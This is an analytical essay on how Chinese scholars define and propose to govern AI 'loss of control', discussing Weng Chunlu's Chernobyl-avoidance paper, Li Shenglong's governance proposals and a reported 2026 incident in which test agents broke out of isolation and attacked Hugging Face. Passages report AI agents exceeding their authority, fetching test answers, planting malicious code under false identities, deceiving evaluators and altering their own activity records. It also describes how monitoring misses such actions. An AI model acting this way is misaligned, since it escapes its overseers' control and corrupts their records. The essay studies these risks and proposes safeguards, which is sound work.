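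The scholars mention malfunction most often but explain it least. Zhang Hongshi distinguishes risks that arise within AI or from its use from secondary risks to public safety and ethics. The first kind includes hallucination (confident false answers), deepfakes and the abuse of data. Zhang lists "system loss of control" among the secondary risks, but does not explain how a model that hallucinates would become one that nobody can stop.

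Li's glossary entry goes a little further with a definition of "behavioral loss of control" from the *White Paper on AI Agent Safety Governance*. The term covers an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software and other tools, that leaves its planned course because its goal was badly specified, it mismanaged resources or it drifted as it developed. These are real causes, though each gets only a few words. The definition also requires "unpredictable physical consequences", which would exclude an agent that emptied a bank's accounts.

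Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, wrote about accidents in a 2025 paper that uses Chernobyl as an image of an AI disaster.

A fault becomes a loss of control when it spreads faster than people can find and contain it. *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning from AI that crosses the line"), an article by Hu Naying in the newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph, gives some reasons why this might happen. Hu is a deputy head of safety governance at the AI institute of CAICT, a Chinese research academy for information and communications technology. As AI enters financial trading, industrial software and energy systems, Hu writes, an unauthorized action in one task could affect connected businesses. Agents that share tools, information and results could make the damage worse, and agents connected to robots could injure people.

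When AI is misused, the danger comes from the user, and the system may do exactly what that user wants. Li still counts one kind of misuse as loss of control, again quoting the 2025 framework. Models learn from very broad collections of text, including basic theory about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Many can also look up further documents while they answer. Without proper management, extremists could use the models to learn how to design, make and use such weapons, and the existing controls on those weapons would then fail.

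This explanation is more complete than anything these writers offer on malfunction, because each step leads to the next. But it describes losing control of knowledge about weapons, while the AI itself still obeys a malicious user. The two problems need different remedies. Developers can reduce misuse by filtering training data, refusing dangerous requests and checking who their users are, but these measures would do little to restrain a system that was pursuing a course of its own. An agency could therefore tighten its filters and report progress on "loss of control" without reducing the danger from such a system.

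Official language encourages people to group misuse with loss of control. In one sentence of the Shanghai speech, as Zhang Hongshi quotes it, Xi asked governments both to prevent misuse and to keep AI under human control.

### He Zhe and the gradual transfer of decisions

People could also lose control without any accident or attack, by letting machines take over one decision after another. Each step may be sensible, because the machine is faster or cheaper. But eventually an organization may have no staff left who could take the decisions back.

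He Zhe, a professor in the Central Party School's department of national governance, touched on this subject when the journal *E-Government* (电子政务) asked several scholars to comment on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, open models had surprised the industry. He Zhe's contribution, *DeepSeek突破背后的人工智能发展与治理变革* (2025) ("AI development and governance reform behind DeepSeek's breakthrough"), starts from the view that people will soon get AI the way they now get electricity. He Zhe describes such a system as available everywhere, efficient and almost inevitable, and expects companies to compete to supply it. The standards for connecting to it would gradually become uniform, first among companies and eventually at the national level.

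He Zhe then asks who and what should be allowed to connect to general AI. People will inevitably do so, in He Zhe's view, through wearable devices and brain interfaces, and the public will probably accept connected humanoid robots too. He Zhe is more concerned about other objects. If every digital device could draw on a large model, a robot dog or even a tree might talk with people and be cleverer than they are, which He Zhe thinks would seriously challenge everyday life and the social order. To guard against this, He Zhe proposes legislation on where general AI may be used and what may connect to it, with each new situation considered separately and cautiously.

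He Zhe seems to use "general AI" to mean today's technology or something close to it, because the robot dog and the tree would connect to a large model. The proposal is therefore meant for the near future and does not depend on superintelligence.

The idea has a practical advantage, because a government may find it hard to inspect what happens inside a model but can decide which products may be sold with a connection, much as it sets rules for electrical appliances. It could also require a way to cut the connection. However, He Zhe does not explain what would go wrong. The talking tree is an example of a strange new situation, and the "challenge" to social order could mean that people become dependent on such objects, are deceived by them, or only feel less special. Dependence comes closest to loss of control, and it seems more likely to come from the brain interfaces and wearables that He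 Zhe regards as inevitable than from a tree.

Uniform standards also have a drawback. If thousands of kinds of device rely on a few models through the same kind of connection, one fault can reach all of them. Rules about what may connect would limit how many devices are exposed but would not make the models more reliable.

Qiu Lin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who is not a Central Party School scholar, went much further in another comment in the same discussion. Qiu cites reports that Shenzhen had introduced 70 "AI civil servants" that draft documents, answer inquiries and identify violations, finishing in two minutes work that used to take two days. Qiu expects governments to shed most of their staff, and officials to manage AI instead of people. AI would lead the work of the tax office and monitor the budget, while a small number of people would sit on ethics committees and act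 as the "last intervener" when AI could not decide.

Qiu welcomes most of this but sees one danger, which is that AI will develop a motive to serve itself once it is more intelligent than people. People assume that AI will always revolve around them, Qiu writes, as they once assumed that the sun revolved around the earth. Qiu says the ethics committees must make sure that AI continues to serve society.

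Qiu gives the committee the right to intervene but says little about how it would know when to. If people step in only when AI reports a problem, a system that had begun to serve itself would have good reason not to report one. The members would also have few colleagues left who understood the work well enough to notice a fault. Qiu also doesn't explain why greater intelligence would produce selfish motives. But the arrangement would be risky even without them, because an unselfish system can make mistakes, and hardly anyone would remain to catch them.

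Yang Jianlei is more optimistic, and expects machines to become "active" partners that can perceive and decide, while workers become "super individuals" who still oversee the whole and make the complex decisions. Yang does not explain why humans would continue to make those decisions once machines were better at them too.

### Systems that act against instructions

Most writers on AI safety mean this last route when they write about losing control. Hu Naying gives the clearest account of it, calling it 行为越界, roughly "crossing the line in behavior". A model crosses the line when it goes beyond the task or authority people gave it, gets around safety restrictions and does things nobody permitted. In Hu's examples, one model fetched the answers to a test from outside. Another judged that its target might be a real system, but explained this away as part of the test and carried on. A third created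 false identities to get malicious code into a real software project, and altered its activity record when somebody questioned it.

Hu identifies three triggers. A person may deliberately provoke the behavior, a model may find a forbidden path while trying to reach its goal, or somebody may have set up the computer environment wrongly and left a way out. Misuse, disobedience and malfunction can thus all lead to the same unauthorized act, and an investigator who sees only the act may not know which one caused it. Hu's list leaves out the gradual transfer of decisions to machines, because a machine is not acting without authorization when people have willingly given it more authority.

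Hu also explains why a model would go beyond its authority without any wish to rebel. If developers train and test models mainly on whether they finish a task, and too little on how, the models may learn to exploit loopholes. A model that works for a long time and tries again after every failure has more chances to find one, and it may not stop even when it recognizes a risk. As models get better at finding alternative routes, they need to recognize the limits of their authority more reliably.

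Weak barriers make this worse. Hu says that telling a model not to go online cannot replace isolating the network, and telling it to stay within its authority cannot replace limiting its permissions. Monitoring may also fail, because a few abnormal actions can go unnoticed among many normal ones, and because tests before release cannot cover the tools and permissions a model receives later.

This is a mechanism whose causes engineers can test and change. Hu says explicitly that such behavior does not prove that AI is conscious. Apparent deception also does not prove that a model has intentions like a person's, though Hu adds that it can do real harm either way.

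The official framework has moved in the same direction. The standards committee issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Zheng Youde's commentary *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026) ("Preventing AI 'loss of control': how China and the United States can cooperate"), it covers models that take resources without authority, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators and break out of isolation. A tester can observe all of these behaviours, whereas the passage Li quoted from the 2025 edition described a machine that wakes up and competes with people for power.

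### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The incident behind much of this writing took place while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Zhong Yan explained on the website of *Qiushi* that the company had lowered the agents' safeguards to find the limits of their ability but had barred them from direct access to the internet. The agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Zhong Yan attributed this to the single-minded pursuit of a goal, without malice.

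The United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI reviewed the case in its first thematic brief, on 21 September 2026. CCTV News's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("As AI crosses the line, how can countries hold it together?") reports that the panel described agents that, without human instruction, communicated across environments meant to be separate, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. The panel also warned that AI accidents can cross companies and borders, and that no single institution or country can identify and handle all the risks.

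By Li's definition, control failed in both ways, though to different degrees. The agents plainly broke the rules. It is less clear whether they abandoned people's goals, because they were trying to do well in a test that people had set. OpenAI intended the agents to succeed and to stay inside, and they pursued success at the expense of staying inside.

Zeng Yi, co-author of the 2021 survey on strong AI and now a professor at Renmin University, told CCTV News that the agents may have learned the methods from the internet, which is full of examples of people solving problems by immoral means. Zeng thought developers had not done enough to teach models that such means are unacceptable. The agents did not intend to hurt anyone. Hu's point about rewarding completion may explain why a model that knows such methods would use them.

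People lost only part of their ability to manage the agents. The deception and concealment weakened OpenAI's supervision, and for a time the people who could have stopped the agents did not know they needed to. Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it and, according to Liu Dian of Fudan University, had considerable trouble before its defense succeeded. Investigators later reconstructed what had happened.

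The delay was longer in a second case. In June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website for health insurance statistics without permission and opened files that were not public. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the case that month. A government cannot intervene in an incident it doesn't know about, so slow reporting is itself a loss of control in Li's second sense.

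Other definitions lead to different conclusions about the July case. The agents acquired outside resources, as in the 2025 framework, but nothing suggests that they became self-aware or competed with people for power. The white paper's "behavioral loss of control" would not apply, because the break-in had no known physical consequences. Under the legal tests, OpenAI would probably have had overall control, because it trained and equipped the agents and organized the exercise, but not effective control, because nobody ordered the attack. Nor did the company lose control of its own technology in the sense of self-reliance.

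Hu says the case does not show that AI in general is out of control. Some of these tests ran without the protections that public products have, Hu adds, so the results do not translate directly into the risk of everyday use. But CAICT ran its own tests to see whether the behavior would recur, and under certain conditions some leading models again exceeded their authority and attacked real systems, so the problem is not confined to one company's mistake.

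Zheng proposes keeping fact, risk assessment and policy apart. It is a fact that models broke out of isolation during a test. Risk assessment covers whether the same thing could happen in ordinary use, how far it could spread and how much damage it could do. Whether to pause research or restrict products is a policy choice. This distinction is useful for reading commentary on the incident, because writers often go straight from the fact to the policy. Zheng also notes that the American companies that issue warnings have kept developing more capable models, and suspects that talk of safety may help them compete. Zheng may be right about their motives, but those motives have no bearing on whether the models broke out during the test.

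No Central Party School author appears to have written about the break-in. The experts on the CCTV program came from Tsinghua, Fudan and Renmin universities. Someone at the school may still have written about it, since a short article in Study Times would be easy to miss.

He Zhe's proposal from the year before would have governments decide what may connect to AI and in which situations. In this case, OpenAI had made a similar decision that its agents should not connect directly to the internet, but they found a way to do so. A law about connections would face the same problem unless it also required barriers that work even if the model does not follow instructions. Hu lists several, including isolated networks, the fewest possible permissions, independent audits, and human approval before an agent touches money, important data or production equipment.

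## A proposal to prevent an AI "Chernobyl"

In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a student at the Central Party School, sets out how a country could avoid an AI disaster on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The paper proposes measures similar to the independent audits and human approvals that Hu recommended in 2026. No other known work by a school author covers AI accidents in such detail.

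Weng, born in 1998, was then a doctoral student in the school's department of politics and law, studying national security policy and law. His paper appeared in issue 6 of 2025 of *China Soft Science* (中国软科学); "soft science" is a Chinese term for research on policy and management. Oriprobe's catalogue lists the journal under the Ministry of Science and Technology, not the Party School. China's National Social Science Fund paid for the research through a major project on national security law, so the subject had official backing, though the conclusions are Weng's own.

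Some of Weng's vocabulary comes from the leadership. In January 2019 Xi opened a study session at the school and told provincial and ministerial chiefs to watch for "black swan" and "gray rhino" events, according to CGTN's *Xi urges major risk prevention to ensure healthy economy, social stability* (2019). A black swan is a shock that nobody expected, and a gray rhino is a visible danger that people ignore. The session's title included a call for 底线思维, or "floor thinking", which means planning from the worst outcome, and China Daily lists science and technology among the areas of risk Xi covered. Weng sorts AI risks into the same two categories, and the 安全底线 (safety floor) in his Chinese title applies floor thinking to AI.

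### What would count as a Chernobyl

Weng uses the phrase AI "Chernobyl" for extreme risks that cross a "safety threshold". In the worst case he describes, AI escapes human control, and society's values, science and technology, and social order then collapse.

It also covers more ordinary failures, because Weng thinks the worst case usually builds up from everyday risks. His examples include a self-driving car that misreads a road sign, a medical AI that makes a fatal error nobody can trace, and a military drone that strikes the wrong target. None of these would bring down a social order. Weng does not set a threshold of deaths, financial losses or length of disruption at which an accident becomes a Chernobyl.

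The paper is not about general AI or superintelligence. In his review of earlier research, Weng mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an "intelligence explosion" and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang's fear that "super AI" would end people's leading place in the world. He later refers once more to a "super AI" that might decrypt data collected today, but does not define the term or give a date for its arrival. His worst case requires only a system that people cannot control, which could still be worse than people at many things.

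Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". Weng, by contrast, wants the rules in place before such a disaster happens.

Weng gives two reasons why AI accidents could grow so large. One is "cognitive asymmetry" (认知不对称). An AI system learns from millions of cases, people learn from experience, and neither can fully follow how the other reached a conclusion. A doctor, for example, may not understand why an AI treats a rare symptom as decisive. Weng expects people who cannot avoid such systems to swing between blind obedience and suspicion.

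The other reason is that some decisions are irreversible. A self-driving car may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, so it acts on a sensor error before anyone can intervene. Small errors may then spread. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, can entrench a mistake, and several systems acting together may behave in ways nobody could have predicted from any one of them.

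### From two stages to four

Weng criticizes the usual way governments deal with risk, which he calls "second-order prevention" (二阶防控) because it has two stages. The authorities decide whether to act while a danger is developing (the process), then choose measures against the harm they expect (the outcome). In a sudden crisis, they usually begin with whatever works fastest and later turn to measures that protect rights and repair the damage done by the first response.

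Weng thinks this approach neglects what comes before the process and what comes after the outcome. Officials pay too little attention to the "subject" (主体), the party that creates the risk, so they apply one general scheme to very different dangers. Laws on biosecurity or data may then punish the responsible parties too lightly to have any effect. Officials also treat the harm as the end of the matter, although its effects continue.

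His alternative is "fourth-order avoidance" (四阶规避), a chain that runs from subject to process to outcome to a new process. Officials would examine the source of the risk, watch how the danger develops, prevent the harm, and stop any harm that does occur from causing further damage to later generations. The standards for the three links are transparency, prevention and blocking.

Weng uses "subject" in different senses. In his biosecurity and data examples, the subjects are people and organizations. When he turns to AI, he calls the machine an "acting subject" and its human makers "designing subjects", although he notes that AI has no legal personality. His "subject" is whatever produces the danger, which is a looser use of the word than in the tool argument, where only a being that acts knowingly can be a subject. But to impose a fine, an official would still have to find a person or company.

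The complaint also applies less to nuclear law, from which Weng takes his metaphor, than to some other fields. Nuclear law often makes a plant's operator liable and requires insurance, according to Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

### Transparency

Weng's transparency standard (透明性基准) is meant to overcome the features of AI that make it hard to assign blame after an accident. If biased training data leads a medical AI to recommend the wrong treatment, the fault could lie with the data supplier, the engineers or the hospital, and often all three have made small errors. Even a correct verdict would come too late to undo the harm, and Weng notes that trading algorithms could cause a trillion-dollar crash in a very short time.

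Weng proposes three measures. First, outside experts with no stake in the company would audit the algorithm with a standard set of tools, tracing every step of a decision without making the source code public. Weng compares this to building rules that require fire exits, because a developer who knows that inspectors are coming will design with the inspection in mind. Second, the system would have to show users what it is about to do and why, and warn them when they repeatedly operate it abnormally. Third, every piece of data would carry a "digital identity card" recording when it was collected, its authorized uses and where it has gone, until technical measures ensure that it has been deleted.

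The audit is a sensible idea, but it requires tools that can trace and explain every step inside a large neural network, and engineers do not yet have such tools. Displaying reasons has a similar weakness, because a system can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. In one of Hu's cases, a model altered its own activity record.

Weng's driving example also conflicts with his own point about speed. He imagines a car that announces a fast-moving object ahead, prepares to brake, and lets the passenger press a button to report a misjudgment. A passenger cannot do that in a tenth of a second, so the button gives nobody control over the current decision, though it may help engineers improve the next one.

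Weng would open AI systems to auditors and users, but he also proposes no duty for a company or a ministry to report an accident. Disclosure mattered a great deal at Chernobyl, where Soviet authorities did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

### Prevention

The preventive standard (预防性基准) requires people to build room for error before a system reaches its safety threshold and causes harm. Weng defines the threshold as the critical point in a particular AI system's development up to which people can still control its risks.

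He argues that a fixed threshold would either hold the technology back or stop protecting anyone once circumstances changed. He therefore wants a "breathing" boundary that moves in response to information about the system's internal state, its surroundings, and past accidents. Developers would have to explain the reason for each change to outside reviewers. Users would see the safety level in real time and receive compensation if a change made their service worse or less safe.

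Weng's boundary can move, but it still needs a value at any given time, and he gives neither a starting value nor a rule for changing it. His definition makes this gap harder to fill, because an official who waits for people to lose control will find the threshold only after the system has crossed it. The nuclear regulators' principle of "affirmative safety" is more usable. Hatz describes proposals to apply it to AI, so that a developer must show in advance that certain risks stay below agreed limits.

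In the most drastic part of the paper, on worst-case planning, Weng asks officials to treat the worst case as certain and assume a system that has crossed the threshold will keep getting worse. He wants every AI to include the rule that "loss of control means self-destruction" (失控即自毁). Monitors would scan the logic behind the AI's decisions as well as its output, and an ethics module the AI could not bypass would check those decisions. Critical systems would also have a physical cut-off independent of the software, like the relay that trips an electrical circuit.

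Under the proposed institutional rules, models able to write code on their own would count as high-risk and undergo a monthly "cognitive audit". Robot owners would pay a deposit in proportion to the most damage their machines could do. If any region detected an extreme risk, authorities could freeze the relevant functions in similar systems worldwide until they had assessed them. Developers would remain liable for life for extreme risks their systems caused.

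Weng treats the worst case as certain for planning purposes, not as a forecast. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Weng could reply that nobody knows the odds for future systems. The estimates Axios collected of the chance of catastrophe range from 99.99% to much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure himself, called such numbers wild guesses.

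But officials who treat every catastrophe as certain cannot decide which to spend money on first. Weng himself needs to rank risks, because he wants the riskiest systems to receive the most protection. His list of high-risk abilities has also quickly become outdated. Most leading models can now write code on their own, so nearly all of them would need the monthly audit, and the category would no longer distinguish the most dangerous models.

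The physical cut-off is the most useful of these measures because it does not depend on the model following instructions, but it would need careful testing. When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly raised the reactor's power, and the reactor exploded. Cutting off an AI that runs a hospital or a power grid could also hurt people if nothing else were ready to take over.

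To address that problem, Weng proposes redundancy and fault tolerance (冗余容错), which he defines as several layers of different safeguards rather than copies of the same one. He compares this to a climber carrying ropes made of different materials. Under his proposal, a city that runs on the newest algorithms would keep a basic offline version that could maintain water and power. Surgical robots would have several emergency plans for each operation. For each point of risk, developers would supply at least three backups based on very different technologies, and outside testers would choose the best combination.

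A simple calculation supports his emphasis on making the backups different. If each of three backups fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If the backups share a flaw that disables all of them one time in 1,000, the chance of losing all three is roughly 1,000 times higher. Even very different backups offer less protection against a system that is looking for ways around them, because its attempts would not be random faults.

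### Blocking harm to later generations

The blocking standard (阻断性基准) requires people to stop today's AI from passing harm on to their descendants. Weng takes it from the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose ethics of responsibility forbids technology that endangers the conditions later generations will live in. Weng applies it to energy, ethical debt and what he calls social deconstruction (社会解构).

Training AI uses electricity, and the resulting carbon emissions leave later generations with more to cut. Weng would grade models on power consumption as well as accuracy, publish a ranking of companies by electricity used per unit of computing, and tax heavy users at rising rates. He would also hold developers responsible for energy use that builds up over generations. He calls for an unbreakable "energy brake", but the chip he describes only sends the user a message when consumption is too high. The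 ranking would not limit total electricity use either, because a company could use less electricity per calculation and then run far more calculations.

Weng uses "ethical debt" (伦理债务) to mean ethical wrongs in today's AI that later generations will have to put right. His main example is the biometric data that face recognition and medical AI collect now, which a future "super AI" might decrypt and abuse. He also counts discrimination and invasions of privacy. Under the proposal, developers would screen new systems for these problems, as doctors screen a pregnancy for inherited disease, and regularly check old systems against current ethical standards. Before launching a new generation of AI, a company would pay to repair the harm done by the previous one. Companies would face stricter reviews after an ethical accident, and a poor "ethical credit" score would reduce their access to computing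 power.

Social deconstruction is the possibility that AI will, within a century, dismantle the way societies organize and value human labor. Weng proposes that factories keep some manual steps and that companies be required to pay for retraining the workers they replace. A certificate similar to an organic food label would show how much human labor goes into a kindergarten or a restaurant meal. Developers would also have to simulate a system's effects on jobs before launching it.

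This part of the paper moves away from the accident in its title. Chernobyl's radioactive contamination resulted from an accident, but training a model would produce emissions and the model would replace jobs even if nothing went wrong. Some of the debts would also be hard to collect, since the company that owes them may no longer exist when the harm appears.

### The standards applied to a medical AI

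Weng's most frequent example is medical AI, and it shows how much an official would have to work out before using the standards. The middle column below restates his requirements as things a health ministry could try to measure.

| Weng's measure | What an official would have to measure | What Weng leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Share of diagnoses that auditors can trace from patient data to result | The share needed to pass |
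| Visible reasons | How often a diagnosis changes when testers remove the stated reason from the patient's record | How closely stated and actual reasons must match |
| Data tracing | Share of records with a complete history, and whether deleted records are really gone | How many gaps are acceptable |
| Safety threshold | Missed diseases, false alarms, changes in the mix of patients, past accidents | All the values, and how to combine them |
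| Ethics module | Effect of a diagnosis on human dignity | Any scale for dignity |
| Physical cut-off | Time needed to disconnect the system, and whether staff can treat patients without it | What should trigger it |
| Doctor's review | Number of answers between reviews | The number |
| Energy use | Electricity per diagnosis and in total | The limit |
| Ethical debt | Amount of biometric data the hospital keeps, for how long and how securely | The size of the compensation |
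| Human skills | Share of diagnoses in which a doctor takes part | The minimum share |

Weng says that a medical advice system must have a doctor check one answer after "a certain number" of questions, but does not specify the number, which greatly affects how many mistakes the doctor would catch. Suppose the system gives 10,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. Checking one answer in 10 would catch about five of the mistakes. Checking one in 1,000 would probably catch none, yet a hospital could say that it followed the rule in either case.

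Weng wants the ethics module to check how much a diagnosis affects human dignity before the patient receives it. A scale for dignity would be harder to supply than a number of answers. A correct diagnosis of dementia may threaten a patient's sense of dignity more than a wrong diagnosis of flu, but withholding the dementia diagnosis would hardly help. A ministry could more easily check whether the patient consented, whether a doctor explained the result, and whether the system makes more errors for some groups than for others.

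### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue against comparing AI to nuclear technology. They identify two errors. The "disruptive technology" error is to group the two together because each stands out from other inventions of its time, while ignoring how differently they work. The "Cold War" error is to treat competition between China and the United States as a repeat of the Soviet–American contest.

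Su and Jia mainly criticize proposals to govern AI internationally the way governments govern nuclear weapons. Weng compares AI with an accident at a power plant, so most of their points about the Cold War do not apply to his comparison. Hatz likewise separates works on arms control and international bodies from works on domestic safety rules, and concludes that an analogy can serve as a warning even if the two technologies are not closely alike. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also draws on the operation of nuclear plants and expressly sets aside the arms race comparison.

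That paper also describes a kind of failure that Weng's measures could miss. It cites research on how Japanese officials followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima accident while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. An AI company could likewise pass every monthly audit while overlooking such knowledge about its own systems.

Su and Jia's warning about frightening analogies applies to nuclear accidents as much as to nuclear bombs. They argue that such analogies turn AI into a security issue, encourage secrecy and push governments toward hasty policy. They would rather compare AI with electricity, the steam engine or the internet, and look to food safety for ideas on regulation. Nuclear accidents have had effects of this kind. Periods of falling investment in the industry follow them closely, according to *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025). But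 many of the industry's safety rules also came from these accidents. Weng could say that he wants those lessons without the accident, and he does insist that a safety floor should not hold back progress. But his ending offers little reassurance, warning that people who trust AI absolutely will become its slaves and suggesting that some workers in vital fields live entirely apart from AI so that it cannot learn how they think. He takes this idea from the "Wallfacers" in the *Three-Body Problem* novels, and admits that it sounds like science fiction.

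Su and Jia also point out that events such as the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments to control nuclear risks, whereas there had been no major AI crisis when they wrote. The July 2026 break-in weakens that point a little, though it was nothing like Chernobyl. Weng's argument that people have to plan for a disaster before the first one happens is a better reply.

Their point about how AI spreads is harder to answer. Chernobyl was one reactor at a known site, while people can copy an AI model cheaply and run it almost anywhere. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which accepts a nuclear comparison based on consequences, also treats the speed of spread as the key difference. Weng's physical cut-off can protect a particular hospital or power grid however many copies of the model exist elsewhere, but it cannot recall a copy that has escaped. The worldwide freeze would fail if the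 people running the copies ignored it.

Su and Jia's most serious objection is that nobody can accurately predict what danger AI poses or where it lies, which they call common ignorance (共同无知). With nuclear technology, they argue, a regulator knows what the danger is but not exactly where it lies, which they call information asymmetry. The objection damages Weng's safety threshold much more than his plans for redundancy. Officials setting a threshold would have to decide what to measure before they knew what kind of accident to expect, while an offline water system would help whatever caused the main one to fail.

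## The laws, institutions and international rules they propose

A government can prepare for accidents it cannot yet describe by deciding in advance who will look for them and what those people may do. Li Shenglong, a professor in the Central Party School's economics department, addresses part of this in *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* (2025). It appeared in *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a theoretical magazine from the publisher of *Qiushi*, about two months after the Politburo's study session on AI. Li quotes Xi's remarks at that session throughout.

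Li argues that governance lags behind technology. In Li's account, laws are out of date, some methods of regulation do not suit AI, and responsibility is scattered among ministries, local governments and companies. The harms Li describes at any length come from today's products: biased algorithms, leaked personal data, and automated mistakes for which nobody is clearly responsible. Li gives loss of control half a sentence, saying that AI might even spin out of control and turn on humanity, but does not explain how.

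Li's main domestic proposals are as follows.

| Instrument | Who would act | When | With what power | Against which risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI legislation | National authorities | Research, development, use and supervision | Binding rules, but no stated penalties | Opaque algorithms, unclear liability |
| Coordination mechanism | Ministries, local governments, companies | From planning onward | Dividing up duties | Gaps and overlaps between agencies |
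| Safety supervision platform | No agency named | As new technologies emerge | Issuing guidelines | Risks of new technologies |
| Red-teaming and other tests | Companies and government departments | Not stated | Guidance only | AI safety risks in general |
| Ethics review | A national committee, and bodies inside companies and institutes | Periodically, and during research | Review and voluntary disclosure | Abuse of the technology |
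| Data rules | Government | When data crosses borders or several parties share it | "Strict regulatory measures" | Leaks and loss of privacy |

Li's plan would give nobody the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. It also has no separate measures for systems more capable than people, so we can judge it on that point only by asking whether each instrument would still work on such a system.

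### One AI law or many

China regulates AI mainly through separate rules for particular kinds of product. Li lists several, including those on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and labels for machine-made content. Officials can write such rules quickly because they need to understand only one product at a time, but products stop fitting the categories. For example, an AI agent that searches the web, writes a program and pays a bill is partly a generative model and partly something that none of these rules was written to cover.

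It is not quite clear what Li wants instead. In one passage Li calls for "comprehensive legislation" on AI at the national level, and in another for "specialized laws and regulations" to set how transparent and explainable algorithms must be and who is liable for them. Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so the English translation may say "laws" where Li means a single AI law.

Li's point that responsibility is scattered is the best argument for a single law. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees online content, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry, and other ministries handle research and policing. When they disagree, only a law or an order from a higher authority can settle which one decides. The best argument against a single law is that a detailed statute would soon lag behind the technology, a problem Li also describes. A short law could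 address both concerns by assigning duties and powers and leaving the technical requirements to standards that agencies can revise. Those standards could also differ by industry, as Li requests.

Legislators have since taken a small step toward it. A revised Cybersecurity Law with an article on AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains this provision in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026) ("Using the rule of law in cybersecurity to protect AI's healthy development"). The provision commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zou sees it as writing into law what officials had learned from the earlier, scattered rules. But the paragraph Zou quotes names no regulator and requires no particular test, so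 most of Li's list remained to be done.

Li doesn't name a regulator either. The coordination mechanism would clarify each department's duties, which would help with ordinary supervision but less in an emergency. If an AI agent were breaking into other companies' computers, several ministries with clearly divided duties might still need a meeting to decide whether to cut it off. One of them would need the power to give that order alone, and a duty to explain its decision afterward.

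### Levels of risk

Many governments apply stricter rules to AI systems that could do more harm, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Zhang Hongshi of the Guangxi Academy proposes a similar system for China. High-risk uses would be subject to safety assessments, tests, continuous monitoring and entry requirements, and other uses to lighter rules. A "negative list" (负面清单) would set out what nobody may do.

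Li sorts by industry instead, and asks for standards and operating guidelines that suit each one. This is sensible for applications, because hospitals and railways have different accidents and their regulators already know a good deal about them. But a general model belongs to no single industry. The same model may summarize patients' records and help somebody find a weakness in a power company's software, and neither the health regulator nor the energy regulator would be responsible for what the model can do. Weng at least judged high risk by what a model can do when he singled out models that write their own code.

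More capable systems would widen this gap because they could do more things that their developers did not plan and that no industry standard covers.

### Tests, monitoring and emergencies

Li wants the state to develop technical tools for preventing AI risks, and mentions red-teaming, evaluations and value alignment. In red-teaming, testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses before somebody else finds them. Evaluations measure what a system can do and how reliably it does it. Value alignment means training a system to act according to human values. AI companies use these tools on their most advanced models, so this part of the plan is the most relevant to systems that could escape control.

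Li says, however, that the tools "provide guidance". Li does not say that a model must pass a test, who would set the pass mark, or what would happen to a model that failed. The value of testing depends greatly on these details. A company that finds a worrying result a week before releasing an expensive model has strong reasons to call the result inconclusive, and guidance would leave the company to decide whether to release it.

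China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which Li cites, already require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The measures were written with content in mind, and they exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a laboratory testing an unreleased model. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule of this kind would not have applied to them. Li's proposed legislation has an advantage here because it would cover research and development as well as use, and could therefore require safeguards before a dangerous experiment as well as before a product launch.

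Li proposes a safety supervision platform whose staff would study where AI is heading, promptly analyze the risks of new technologies and periodically publish guidelines on preventing them. The idea comes from a July 2024 Central Committee decision, which Li quotes, that called for a system of AI safety supervision. A permanent staff is a good answer to the objection that nobody knows what danger AI will pose, because they could watch for dangers as they emerge. To notice them early, however, the staff would need enough access to evidence, and the most informative evidence is inside companies, in test results and records of what unreleased models did. Li asks for platforms on which government, companies, universities and social organizations share information, but does not require companies to hand over information that embarrasses them.

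Emergency response is the least developed part of these proposals. Li quotes Xi's call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but describes only the platform work for monitoring and early warning. Periodic guidelines are too slow for an event that unfolds over hours. Somebody has to detect the problem, tell whoever can act, decide how much to switch off, and keep hospitals and power supplies running in the meantime. Zhang Hongshi goes a little further by recommending emergency drills, joint supervision across departments and responsibilities assigned to specific posts. Drills may be more useful than another set of principles because they test whether the person with the authority to disconnect a system can be reached and whether the switch works.

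He Zhe's rules on connections could also help in an emergency, because they govern the points where an AI system connects to the outside world, whereas Li's proposals mostly concern planning.

### Liability

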